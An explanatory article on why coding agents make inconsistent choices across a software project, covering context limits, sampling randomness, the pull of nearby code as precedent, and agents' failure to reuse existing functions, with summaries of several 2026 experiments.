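# Why coding agents make inconsistent choices across a project, and how shared code and automated checks constrain them

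## Coding agents, project conventions, and what inconsistency looks like

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read a software project, edit its files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A programmer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as "add a delete button to the invoices page", and gets back changed files and a short note about them. Often the new code works but does not match the code around it. It may follow a different naming scheme, handle errors differently or duplicate code the project already had.

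### What happens in one session

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts and runs its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

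To add the delete button, the model might search the project for "invoice", open the file that draws the invoices page, write the button into it and run the project's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error, changes the code and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups such steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but notes that they blend together in practice.

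An agent's context is the text the model can take into account at a given moment: the request, the instructions, the files it has opened so far, and the output of its commands. The context is limited in size, and a large project will not fit. A file in the same folder may therefore be missing from the context because the agent never opened it. Suppose the orders page already has a delete button. An agent that works on the invoices page without looking at the orders page has no information about what that button looks like.

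A session is one run of an agent, and most of the context is lost when it ends. According to Anthropic's documentation, each new Claude Code session starts without the conversation from earlier ones, although a user can reopen an old session. The project's files remain, as does any instruction file the developers have written for agents. Claude Code also keeps notes for itself and loads up to the first 200 lines of them at the start of a session. But if an agent chooses a shade of red in one session and doesn't record why, an agent in a new session can find the colour in the code without knowing the reason for it.

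### Requirements, conventions and tests

A repository is a project's collection of files together with the history of changes to them. A pull request is a proposal to change the repository. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes how a pull request on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, puts the proposed changes, a discussion and a button for accepting the changes in one place. A functional test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result. For example, it might create an invoice, delete it and confirm that it is gone. Continuous integration is a service that runs the tests, and often other checks, whenever someone proposes a change.

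A functional requirement states what the software must do. A convention is a project's preferred way of doing something where other ways would work as well. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) defines a convention more narrowly, as "a syntactic restriction not imposed by a programming language's grammar", because it studies naming and formatting. Its distinction between laws, which a team has written down and enforces, and mores, which are habits that grew up without anyone stating them, is useful for the wider sense too. Even the team's own programmers have trouble following all the mores.

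When a task does not settle which way to go, it leaves an open choice. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, built their experiments on six such choices, each with two implementations that pass the same tests. In one of them a web server has to return a task's identification number, and can send it either as a number or as text:

```python
{"id": task.id}         # sends  "id": 1
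{"id": str(task.id)}    # sends  "id": "1"
```

A test that accepts both might look like this:

```python
assert str(response.json["id"]) == "1"
```

The test converts whatever it receives to text before comparing, so both versions pass. A programmer could write a stricter test that accepts only the number, which would make the number a functional requirement instead of an open choice. Anything that shows up in the program's output can be tested this way, but somebody has to think of it first, and most of a project's habits never get a test of their own. Variable names and line layout don't affect what the program computes, so a test that runs the program and checks the result can't detect whether they follow the project's conventions.

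*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. An agent fixed a reported problem, and its change passed the full test suite but broke a project convention. Django's guide for contributors says to check true-or-false values with a command called `assertIs`, and the agent had used `assertTrue`. The rule exists because `assertTrue` also accepts values that merely count as true, such as a non-empty list. Here the two commands would have behaved identically, because the agent was checking the output of a Python function that only returns true or false.

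An agent also can't rely on general knowledge of good practice. Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies each saved change, and Flask, another Python web framework, prohibits one, so an agent can't infer from skill at Python whether to include one. Dang and colleagues collected 823 rules from the documentation of 12 projects and found only 12 with a close counterpart in another project. They matched rules by shared wording, which would miss the same rule phrased differently, so the true overlap is probably larger.

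Conventions therefore come to light in other automated checks or in human review. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that many agent-written changes pass their unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) but fail the project's broader continuous-integration checks, some over style and some because they broke something else. For human review, the best-known evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and rejected about a third of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly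 half of the agent-written pull requests that had passed the automated tests.

That half includes changes rejected for reasons other than breaking conventions. Some did not fix the problem or damaged other code, and the category that includes ignoring the project's standards also includes code that is merely wordy. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and they ran on models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are now more than a year old. Even with these limits, the results show a gap between passing the tests and being acceptable to the project's maintainers.

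### Three kinds of inconsistency

**Surface style** is how code looks: names, spacing, brackets, the order of lines where order has no effect. *ContextCov* (2026) takes an example from VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, whose guidelines ask programmers to leave out brackets that the language does not need:

```ts
onChange((event) => save(event));   // works, breaks the guideline
onChange(event => save(event));     // works, follows it
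```

Researchers were cataloguing such differences before agents were widely used. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) classifies how language models' coding style differs from that of human developers. Reviewers of agents' pull requests still deal with these differences. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports repairs that include correcting names and formatting and removing code that an agent had imported but never used.

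**Repeated patterns** are short pieces of logic that many parts of a program need, each in its own version. Every page that looks up a record has to cope with the record not being there. Here are two ways of doing it in Flask, modelled on another of the choices that Zhu and colleagues tested:

```python
# in one file
if task is None:
    return {"error": "Task not found"}, 404

# in another file
if task is None:
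    raise NotFound("Task not found")
```

Either way the browser receives the code 404, which means "not found". But the first version writes the reply directly, while the second raises an exception that another part of the program turns into a reply. If all the files raise the exception, a programmer can record every failed lookup in one place. If only half of them do, that record will miss the failed lookups in the other files. The format of successful replies can also vary, with one part of the server sending `{"id": 1}` and another `{"data": {"id": 1}}`.

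**Repeated decisions made anew** are cases where the project has already settled a matter, often in code that anyone could call, and an agent settles it again. The project below has a function for displaying dates. A later session did without it:

```js
formatDate(order.created)                     // 2026-12-05
invoice.created.toISOString().slice(0, 10)    // 2026-12-05
```

The results look the same, and in most tests they will be. The built-in `toISOString`, though, converts to universal time first. If `formatDate` uses the viewer's own time zone, then an invoice that someone in New York creates at nine in the evening on 5 December will carry the date 6 December, and an order from the same minute will not. Colours go the same way, usually with less at stake:

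```css
.order-delete   { background: #d32f2f; }
.invoice-delete { background: #dc2626; }
.member-delete  { background: #c62828; }
```

Those are three reds for one kind of button. Nobody wanted three.

Functional tests are no better at catching duplicated logic than at catching stray brackets. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of five related tasks, starting a fresh session for each task but carrying the files forward. The agents ran on four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra. By the fifth task, about half of the chains contained logic that an agent had written again instead of calling the existing version, while the share of tests passed had hardly changed. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an account on a New York University web page, describes one person's experience, mostly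 with Claude Opus 4.5. It similarly reports that it is easy to end up with 2,000 lines of Python, most of which repeat what other code already does.

The boundaries between the three are not sharp. For example, once a team moves the check for a missing record into a single function, a programmer who writes the check by hand is remaking a settled decision. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A program can correct brackets without understanding the code, but someone has to decide which shade of red is right.

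### Forty delete controls

Take an invented web application with 40 places where a user can delete something. Agents built them over several months, in separate sessions, each with a task along the lines of "let users delete invoices". No task said what a delete control should look like. Four of the 40 turned out like this:

| Page | Colour | Label | What happens on a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | red, `#d32f2f` | Delete | A box asks "Are you sure?" |
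| Invoices | red, `#dc2626` | Remove | The invoice disappears at once |
| Team members | red, `#c62828` | Delete member | The user must type the member's name |
| Comments | grey | a dustbin icon | The comment disappears, with an "Undo" link for five seconds |

In each session, the agent also wrote a test that clicks the control, completes any confirmation step and checks that the record is gone. All 40 tests pass.

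All three kinds of inconsistency are present. The functions behind the buttons have names like `handleDelete` and `onRemoveClick`, which differ in surface style. The confirmation step is a repeated pattern, but each page has its own version. The colours and labels are decisions that the agent made from scratch in each session. If the company wants every deletion to ask for confirmation, a developer who searches the code for "Delete" will miss the invoices page, which most needs the change, because its button says "Remove".

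Some of the variation may be justified. Removing a colleague from a team is more serious than removing a comment, and a good designer might ask for more confirmation. But the code does not record which differences were intentional, so a later reader, human or agent, who finds four ways of deleting things cannot tell which exceptions were deliberate.

### Drift before agents, and with them

Human teams also write inconsistent code. Programmers call it drift when parts of a project that should follow one convention diverge over time. Allamanis and colleagues found in 2014 that about a third of the code reviews they examined contained remarks about conventions, and nearly a quarter contained suggestions about names. In one example, a Microsoft developer submitted code with no functional fault, but a colleague objected that the names `res` and `str` weren't descriptive enough, and they became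 `queryResults` and `queryStrings`.

The remedies are also old. Programmers have published style guides since the 1970s, and linters, which check code against stated rules without running it, date from the same decade. Long before agents were common, web developers commonly used libraries of ready-made interface parts, which let a team design its delete button once and use it everywhere.

The drift can come much faster with agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started from an empty repository in late August 2025 and let Codex write every line. Five months later the project had about a million lines of code and about 1,500 accepted pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end. Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including uneven and poor ones, and the code drifted. For a time the team spent every Friday,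 a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Lopopolo does not count the inconsistencies or compare the project with one written by hand, so we can't tell from this account how much worse agents are, if they are worse at all. But OpenAI sells Codex, so it had little reason to exaggerate the time spent on cleanup.

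## How an agent settles a choice the task leaves open

Three sessions might choose three different reds because a language model picks its words partly at random, or because each session had different code and instructions in its context. Recent experiments can separate the two effects, and for the small choices they cover, context matters much more. Chance still plays a part, and even a small amount of it could cause a lot of trouble in a large project.

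### Drawing the next token

A model writes code one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. From all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

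```
p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / ( exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_K / T) )
```

Here `z_i` is the score of token `i`, `K` is the size of the vocabulary, and `T` is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the vocabulary again for the next token.

Suppose an agent can return a task's ID as a number or as text. The model has just written `"id": `, and only two continuations have any real chance. We'll use invented scores of 4 for `task`, which leads to the number, and 1 for `str`, which leads to text. At a temperature of 1, the probability of `task` is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%. The agent will therefore write the text version in roughly one session out of 20, even if nothing about the task or the project has changed. Halving the temperature raises the probability of `task` to 99.8%,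 and doubling it lowers the probability to 82%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

In practice, even a temperature of zero usually doesn't make identical requests produce identical replies, because the model's scores vary slightly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in 2025.

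Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the open model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and all 1,000 replies matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the changed software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

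Rounding matters most when a model's options have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models and types of chip, and found that they varied negligibly when close to 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. So a rounding error might change which of two almost equally likely shades of red a model picks, but it won't change a line that the model is very likely to write one way.

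### Small differences grow

An agent adds everything it writes to its context, so one different token changes the input for every later one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to let programmers loop over the pages of a `Paginator`, a class that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, began with the same 93 tokens at temperature zero. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, eventually inserted the new code in the wrong place, and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

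That pair was among 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, ten for each of 500 reported problems under each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one harness, runs of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for this kind of work, diverged at a median of the fifth token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. In the other harness, the same model solved 53% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 16% in all five.

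Similar variation appears with later models. *WatchPoint* (2026), a set of web-development tasks, compares first attempts from two identical set-ups at temperature zero. With the model M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one set-up and failed in the other. With GLM-5, 104 of 820 did. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested three harnesses with each of two open models, running each pairing 52 times on the same task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Quality typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings, so a team that tried each agent once could easily have picked the worse one.

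Some newer models vary less from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026), another web-development benchmark, repeated its full evaluation three times for several models. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. That is roughly a sixfold difference, though three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

All of these figures describe scores, and two programs can get the same score with very different code. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) gives more direct evidence on consistency. Seven identical runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 41 and 626 lines of CSS, the code that sets colours, spacing and layout on a web page. Their functional scores were all between 38 and 42, and the amount of CSS did not correlate with the score. Six runs of the next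 version, Opus 4.7, varied much less, from 273 to 395 lines. An operator who wants less variation can't always turn the temperature down, because only one model in that experiment, which ran locally, gave full control over the setting.

### Forty independent draws

Suppose the team behind the application with 40 delete controls has settled on one red, and that each session uses it with a probability of 0.95. Suppose too that the sessions are independent, so that one session's result has no bearing on another's. Then the expected number of controls in the wrong colour is 40 × 0.05, or two. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times:

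```
0.95^40 = 0.13
```

An agent that gets each control right 95% of the time would thus produce a fully consistent application only about one time in eight. About one application in seven would have four or more wrong controls. The agent would need to be right about 98.3% of the time per control to have an even chance of getting them all right, and even at 99% the chance would be only 67%.

This arithmetic is correct if the sites are independent and equally risky. But the same 95% average could come from a project where 38 sites conform every time and two never do, perhaps because the agent copies an old file nearby. Both projects average two wrong controls, but they differ when someone reruns a failed task. If the wrong colour was random, a second session will get it right 19 times out of 20, whereas if it came from the old file, every new session will repeat the mistake.

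Researchers can test this explanation by running the same task many times on the same project to see whether the choices vary. They can then change the files and see whether the choices change with them.

### Six pairs of equivalent code

Zhu and colleagues did this in October 2026, with 5,625 runs. They used four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. Most runs used a small task-manager application that the researchers had built in Flask. It had six endpoints (addresses at which the server answers a particular kind of request), each in its own file. Three were for creating, updating and listing tasks, and the other three did the same for projects. The agents had to add a seventh endpoint that fetches a single task.

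In each run, the job left the agent to choose between the two versions in one of the six pairs below. Both versions passed the tests, so a separate program inspected the code to see which one the agent had written. The researchers ran each combination of agent, choice and project state 15 times, each time in a new session on a fresh copy of the project.

| Open choice | What the agents wrote by default | The other version |
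|---|---|---|
| Identification number | a number, `"id": 1` | text, `"id": "1"` |
| Names of fields | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Format of a successful reply | the data alone, `{...}` | a wrapper, `{"data": {...}}` |
| Name of a true-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Missing record | `return` an error with code 404 | `raise NotFound` |
| Label for a priority level | a lookup table, `LABELS[priority]` | a chain of `if` and `elif` |

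To find the agents' defaults, the researchers first deleted all six endpoints, so the agents had a working application but no example to copy. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents chose the version in the middle column. All four agents had the same six defaults, although they came from two companies and ran in two harnesses. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write that code in Python and Flask. The other version adds a conversion, a wrapper or another step the task doesn't require.

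With nothing to copy, the agents were close to deterministic on choices like these. In 23 of the 24 groups, all 15 runs made the same choice. If each run had followed the default with a probability of 0.95, a group would have been unanimous 46% of the time, which works out to about 11 of the 24 groups.

The researchers then restored the six endpoints and rewrote them to use the version that the agents did not prefer. The agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. When choosing between an `if` chain and a lookup table, they wrote the `if` chain in all 60 runs, even though they had used the lookup table in 59 of 60 runs when there was nothing to copy.

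In the experiments on precedent, the task description told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without saying which choice was being tested. This wording is realistic, since many projects give contributors the same general advice. But the results come from agents that were asked to conform, and they might conform less without the request.

Many programmers think an agent's training habits override a project's own conventions. The June 2026 tianpan.co blog post *The Idiom Your Coding Agent Wrote Around Instead Of Using* argues that whenever an agent writes something new, it follows the typical public code in its model's training data. The post retells a story from a payments team whose code passed errors along in a homemade wrapper called `Result`, used in about 200 places. Six months after the team adopted a coding agent, about a third of the new functions ignored the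 wrapper.

The story is second-hand, and the experiment contradicts the general claim, since the seventh endpoint was new code too. Each could still be accurate for its own case. The project in the experiment was tiny, so the relevant files were hard to miss. In a large payments system, an agent may open three files that happen not to use `Result` and then have only its default to follow.

### Mixed precedent, and where it sits

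Real projects are rarely consistent, so the researchers also mixed the two versions. The new endpoint belongs with the task endpoints, so they called those local files and the project endpoints sibling files. They kept all the sibling files on one version and switched zero, one, two or three local files to the other. Across all pairs and agents, the agents adopted the other version in 0%, 21%, 49% and 96% of runs, respectively.

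Those averages hide large differences between the agents. For the identification number, this is how many of 15 runs returned it as text:

| Local files that return text | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 2 (of 14) | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 12 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Three | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The results also differed between pairs. When two of the three local files used a particular name for a true-or-false field, the agents adopted it in only one of 60 runs, but when all three files used it, they adopted it in all 60. Even when all three local files used the wrapper around successful replies, the two Claude models adopted it in only 17 of 30 runs and went back to their default in the other 13. So a default can still influence an agent that has seen precedent against it.

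The number of examples is a poor guide to what an agent will do. In the runs above, the same files always carried the other version for a given count. Moving the examples to different files changed the results sharply in three of the four settings tested. GPT-6 Sol had two example files that returned the identification number as text and one that returned it as a number. It returned text in none of 15 runs when the text examples were the files for creating and updating tasks, and in all 15 when they were the files for updating and listing tasks. Sonnet 4.6 chose `projectId` in 11 of 15 runs when only the list file used it, and in none when the other two files used it instead. Placement made no detectable difference with Opus 4.8.

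Where placement mattered, the list file had the largest effect. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why. A plausible reason is that listing tasks is the operation most similar to fetching one, since both read data and return it, while the other two files change data. A programmer looking for code to copy would probably start with the list file too. Because the effect varied by file, the figures of 21% and 49% depend partly on which files the researchers picked.

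The sibling files had almost no influence. When all three sibling files used the other version and all three local files did not, agents adopted that version in 13 of 360 runs. When the positions were reversed, they adopted it in 347. Having a file in context is not enough to make an agent copy it. In the 45 runs where Sonnet 4.6 had to choose a format for the identification number and some sibling files differed from the local ones, it had all the relevant project files in its context every time. In 22 of those runs, it explicitly discussed the conflict in its transcript but still followed the local files.

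But when sibling files matched the local ones, the models followed the local pattern more often. Sonnet 4.6 used the wrapper in 8 of 15 runs when only the local files had it and in all 15 when every file did. Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 15.

The agents also preferred local code outside the laboratory project. The researchers took four open-source web servers written in Python, Go and TypeScript, rewrote the relevant parts in one version or the other, and asked the agents to add a new endpoint. All 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify followed the local files on error handling, and 355 of 417 did on the format of replies. The other 62 left out the wrapper that the local files used, so here too the agents fell back on their default. Sonnet 4.6 never used the wrapper in 30 attempts on the Go project but always used it in two of the other projects.

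### Telling the agent what to choose

Sometimes a team wants new code to differ from old code, such as when it is halfway through changing a convention. The researchers tested this with two of the six pairs, the identification number and the wrapper, and with two agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. They made all six existing endpoints use the opposite of the version they wanted, then varied the information about the wanted version in the task description.

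| Guidance in the task description | Runs that passed the tests and used the wanted version |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| The rule and the example | 60 of 60 |

The example was a line of code written in the wanted version, with no statement that it should override anything. GPT-6 Sol followed it in all 30 runs. Sonnet 4.6 used the wrapper in 8 of 15 runs and never returned the identification number as text. This is surprising because Sonnet had been the quickest to pick up that same format from a single file in the project. Zhu and colleagues interpret the example as one more precedent, competing with six others. The written rule resolves the conflict by specifying which version takes priority.

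However, the rule in the experiment always included both the version to use and a statement that the rule took precedence over the existing code. A typical line in a project's guidelines includes only the version to use. The experiment didn't test a rule without the statement of priority, so we can't tell how much of the success came from that statement.

Where the agents found the rule made no measurable difference. In a further 180 runs, they produced the wanted version in all 60 runs with the rule in the task description, all 60 with it in the instruction file that the harness loads at the start of a session, and none of the 60 without it. The researchers repeated the test in the four open-source projects, where existing local code sent replies without a wrapper but an instruction file asked for one. Success rose from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. All three failures came from Sonnet 4.6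 in a single project, and in one of them it used the wrapper but broke something else.

Each run in these experiments had only one rule to follow, and it was directly relevant to the task, so the experiments don't measure how well agents comply when dozens of rules apply at once.

### How much is chance

Zhu and colleagues published the result for every group of 15 identical runs, so the effects of chance and context can be roughly separated. The experiments on defaults and precedent contain 216 such groups. Runs within a group had the same agent, task and starting files, so any differences between them must be due to chance.

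In 168 of the groups, the local files agreed or did not exist. The runs were unanimous in 159 of these groups, and about one run in 90 went against the majority of its group. In the other 48 groups, the local files disagreed. The runs were unanimous in only 20 of these, and about one run in seven went against the majority.

The amount of chance in an agent's choice therefore depends on the code it is looking at. If one choice in 90 deviates, 40 sites would all match about 64% of the time. If one in seven does, around six of the 40 would differ from the rest. Mixed code thus tends to lead to more mixed code, and whatever a session writes becomes precedent for the next. The differences between groups were larger still. Rewriting the local files could move a group from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15, which rerunning alone would not have done.

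Chance and context are also harder to separate in a real project than in one with six short endpoint files. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each task ten times on the same code and found that the number of files the agent opened varied widely across runs. A random difference early in a session can therefore change which files the agent reads, and those files can almost completely determine its choice. This happened in the Django example, where a slightly different sentence led to a different search. The inconsistency between the two results is in a sense random, but a rule in the instruction file would reach both sessions, whichever files the agent opened.

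### Beyond six small choices

The six choices in the experiment each had two options and a strong default, but larger choices don't always have a strong default. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 open requests, such as "how do i deploy this?", and recorded which product or library it picked. Both work at Amplifying, which sells this kind of benchmark to toolmakers. With the models of February 2026, the type of project affected the pick more than the wording of the request did. To put an application online, Claude Code chose the hosting service Vercel for the JavaScript projects and usually chose another, Railway, for the Python project. Across five ways of phrasing the request, the pick stayed the same 76% of the time on average.

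Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5. For continuous integration, the model picked the same service in all 55 of its identifiable answers. But in eight of the 20 categories, no single answer reached half of the total. Much of that spread comes from pooling different kinds of project, so it doesn't measure how much the model's choices vary by chance. In a narrower comparison, Fable 5 picked the same service for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) in all nine answers, while Opus 4.8 split its nine answers five, three and one among three services. These two models from the same company had different defaults, unlike the four agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, whose defaults were identical.

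Agents can have strong defaults even when a choice has many options. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares agents with human research teams on a social-science question that leaves the statistical method open. The largest group of identical statistical models had three members among the human teams and 17 or 18 for each of the two agents. Most of the agents' duplicates came from repeatedly checking one preferred analysis, so the difference is smaller than these counts suggest. Still, the agents did not choose at random among the possible methods.

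The colour of a delete button may be a different sort of choice, because no shade of red is the most direct option in the way that `task.id` is the most direct way to return an identification number. Several shades could have nearly equal scores, and sampling and rounding errors are most likely to change the choice when scores are close. The fifteenfold range in the amount of CSS from Opus 4.6 is consistent with this. Nobody measured colours in these experiments, so the share of chance in the three reds is unknown, but it is probably higher than one in 90.

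The delete controls also raise a case that Zhu and colleagues didn't test. An agent that adds the first delete button to the invoices page has no local example to follow, only sibling examples on the orders page and elsewhere. In the experiment, sibling files always appeared alongside local files that they either agreed with or opposed. Sibling examples might have a real influence on the agent's choice when nothing closer contradicts them, as the results for the wrapper suggest. Or the agent might fall back on its default, as it did when there was no precedent at all. The experiment can't show which, and this case arises every time someone adds a new kind of page.

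## Why agents rewrite code the project already has

An agent can imitate a project's code faithfully and still write functions it should have reused. If the project has a `formatDate` function, a new page should call it, because a second date function is one more thing to maintain, even if it matches the project's style. To reuse the function, an agent has to suspect that it exists, search for it, recognise it under an unfamiliar name, judge that it fits, and then call it. Failing at any of these steps rarely stops the work, because the agent can write the function again.

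### From suspicion to call

The agent that formatted an invoice date with `toISOString`, although the project had `formatDate`, may have failed at the first step. JavaScript can format a date in one line, so an agent may never suspect that the project has its own function for it.

An agent that suspects the project already has the code it needs still has to find it. Agents usually search by text, with tools like `grep`, which lists every line containing a given word. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), Codex searched this way for the functions it would have to change to fix a reported bug. In 83% of cases, its top five guesses included all of them. When it failed, it sometimes found a call to a function but didn't go on to the function itself, or confused functions with similar names. Bug reports often contain an error message or a function name to search for, while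 a request for a new feature may contain neither. If the search fails, the agent writes a new function and may wrongly conclude that the project didn't have one.

Names matter at the next step too. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed the classes, functions and files of well-known Python projects before asking agents to fix bugs in them. `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. Three models, including GPT-5.4-mini, had success rates 6 to 7 percentage points lower after the renaming and took 33% to 112% more actions. The agents had partly relied on names they knew from training. On 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, renaming and other disguises did not lower that model's success rate, though the model took 8% more actions. The study tested bug fixing rather than searching for helpers, but a private project's names are all new to the model.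 An agent could have a date function called `fmtD` in its context and not notice what it does.

Then the agent has to decide whether the function fits. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse with three small C++ tasks on 23 set-ups, about half of them agents and the rest models without a harness. When it was clear how to reuse the existing code, 22 of the 23 passed. None passed when they first had to restructure the existing code, or when they had to route a new kind of input through it. In the routing task, the program could already read and check search filters, and had to accept a short form such as `status=open, priority=3`. The shortcut was to write a second parser with its own checks, which is worse than a plain copy because it may accept inputs that the original rejects. A pass also required correct behaviour, so some of the failures may have been ordinary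 bugs, and the agents could read files but not run commands.

Finally, the agent has to call the function. It may read a suitable function and still write its own, which leaves a duplicate. It may also choose a function by its name without reading the code, which can cause a bug if, for instance, `formatDate` uses the viewer's time zone and the page needs UTC.

### Reading code without reusing it

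Ma and colleagues used 75 five-task chains, set in five established Python libraries, to find where in this sequence agents fail. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each task by picking related internal functions from the library and inventing a job that needed them. The instructions described the job without naming the functions. Sol also wrote a reference solution for each task, which had to call those functions and, from the second task on, functions from earlier in the chain.

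Four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) attempted every chain in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 tasks. The mini-SWE-agent harness offers only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. Each agent had to build on its own earlier code, even if that code had failed its tests. From the second task on, the instructions listed and described the functions the agent had already written and encouraged it to reuse them.

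The reuse rate is the share of functions called by the agent's code, out of those that the reference solution calls. Ma and colleagues measured it separately for the library's functions and the agent's own. They also recorded whether the agent had read each function during the task, counting even one line as reading. These are the averages over the eight pairings of model and harness:

| | First task | Fifth task |
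|---|---|---|
| Library functions the agent read | 84% | 35% |
| Library functions its code called | 65% | 61% |
| Its own earlier functions that its code called | 84% (second task) | 69% |
| Chains containing a rewritten function | 14% | 51% |

Across all five tasks, reuse of library functions ranged from 49% for Qwen3.7-plus in mini-SWE-agent to 76% for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode. Pairings of model and tool that read more of the library generally reused more of it, so agents often failed to reuse functions because they hadn't explored enough. By the fifth task, though, agents were calling many library functions they had not read in that session. Ma and colleagues think the agents picked up these calls from their own earlier code.

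Every pairing read at least 98.9% of the functions the agents had written themselves, yet left between 14% and 33% uncalled, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain why agents didn't reuse them. In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function for seaborn, a library for drawing charts, that subtracts each group's average from its values. The next task needed the same calculation, and its instructions listed the function. The agent read the whole function, then wrote the logic again. Its version passed all ten tests but took 262 lines, compared with 68 for the reference solution, which called the function.

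Ma and colleagues blame the agents' disposition, but the experiment leaves room for other explanations. The agents were instructed not to modify existing files, so they could not adjust a function that almost fitted. Between 28% and 72% of tasks passed every test, depending on the pairing, so many of the earlier functions were faulty, and rewriting a faulty function can be sensible. The reference solution is also not the only good one, so an agent might not have needed a function it didn't call. The count of rewritten functions is stricter, because it includes an existing function only if the new code doesn't call that function but does call at least 80% of the functions that it calls.

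A further experiment, with Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, varied the information about earlier work in the instructions. With no information, the agent's code called 30% of its own earlier functions. With the list of names and descriptions, it called 68%. With the complete source code of the earlier tasks, it called 29%, and 95% of the chains contained a rewritten function by the end. Only the list came with specific encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the difference. However, with the list, the agent opened half as many files as it did with no information, and its reuse of library functions was 51% instead of 59%.

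### Copies in different words

Researchers call duplicated code a clone and distinguish four types:

| Type | How the copies differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only in spacing and comments |
| 2 | Also in names and fixed values |
| 3 | Also in some added, removed or changed statements |
| 4 | They do the same job with different code |

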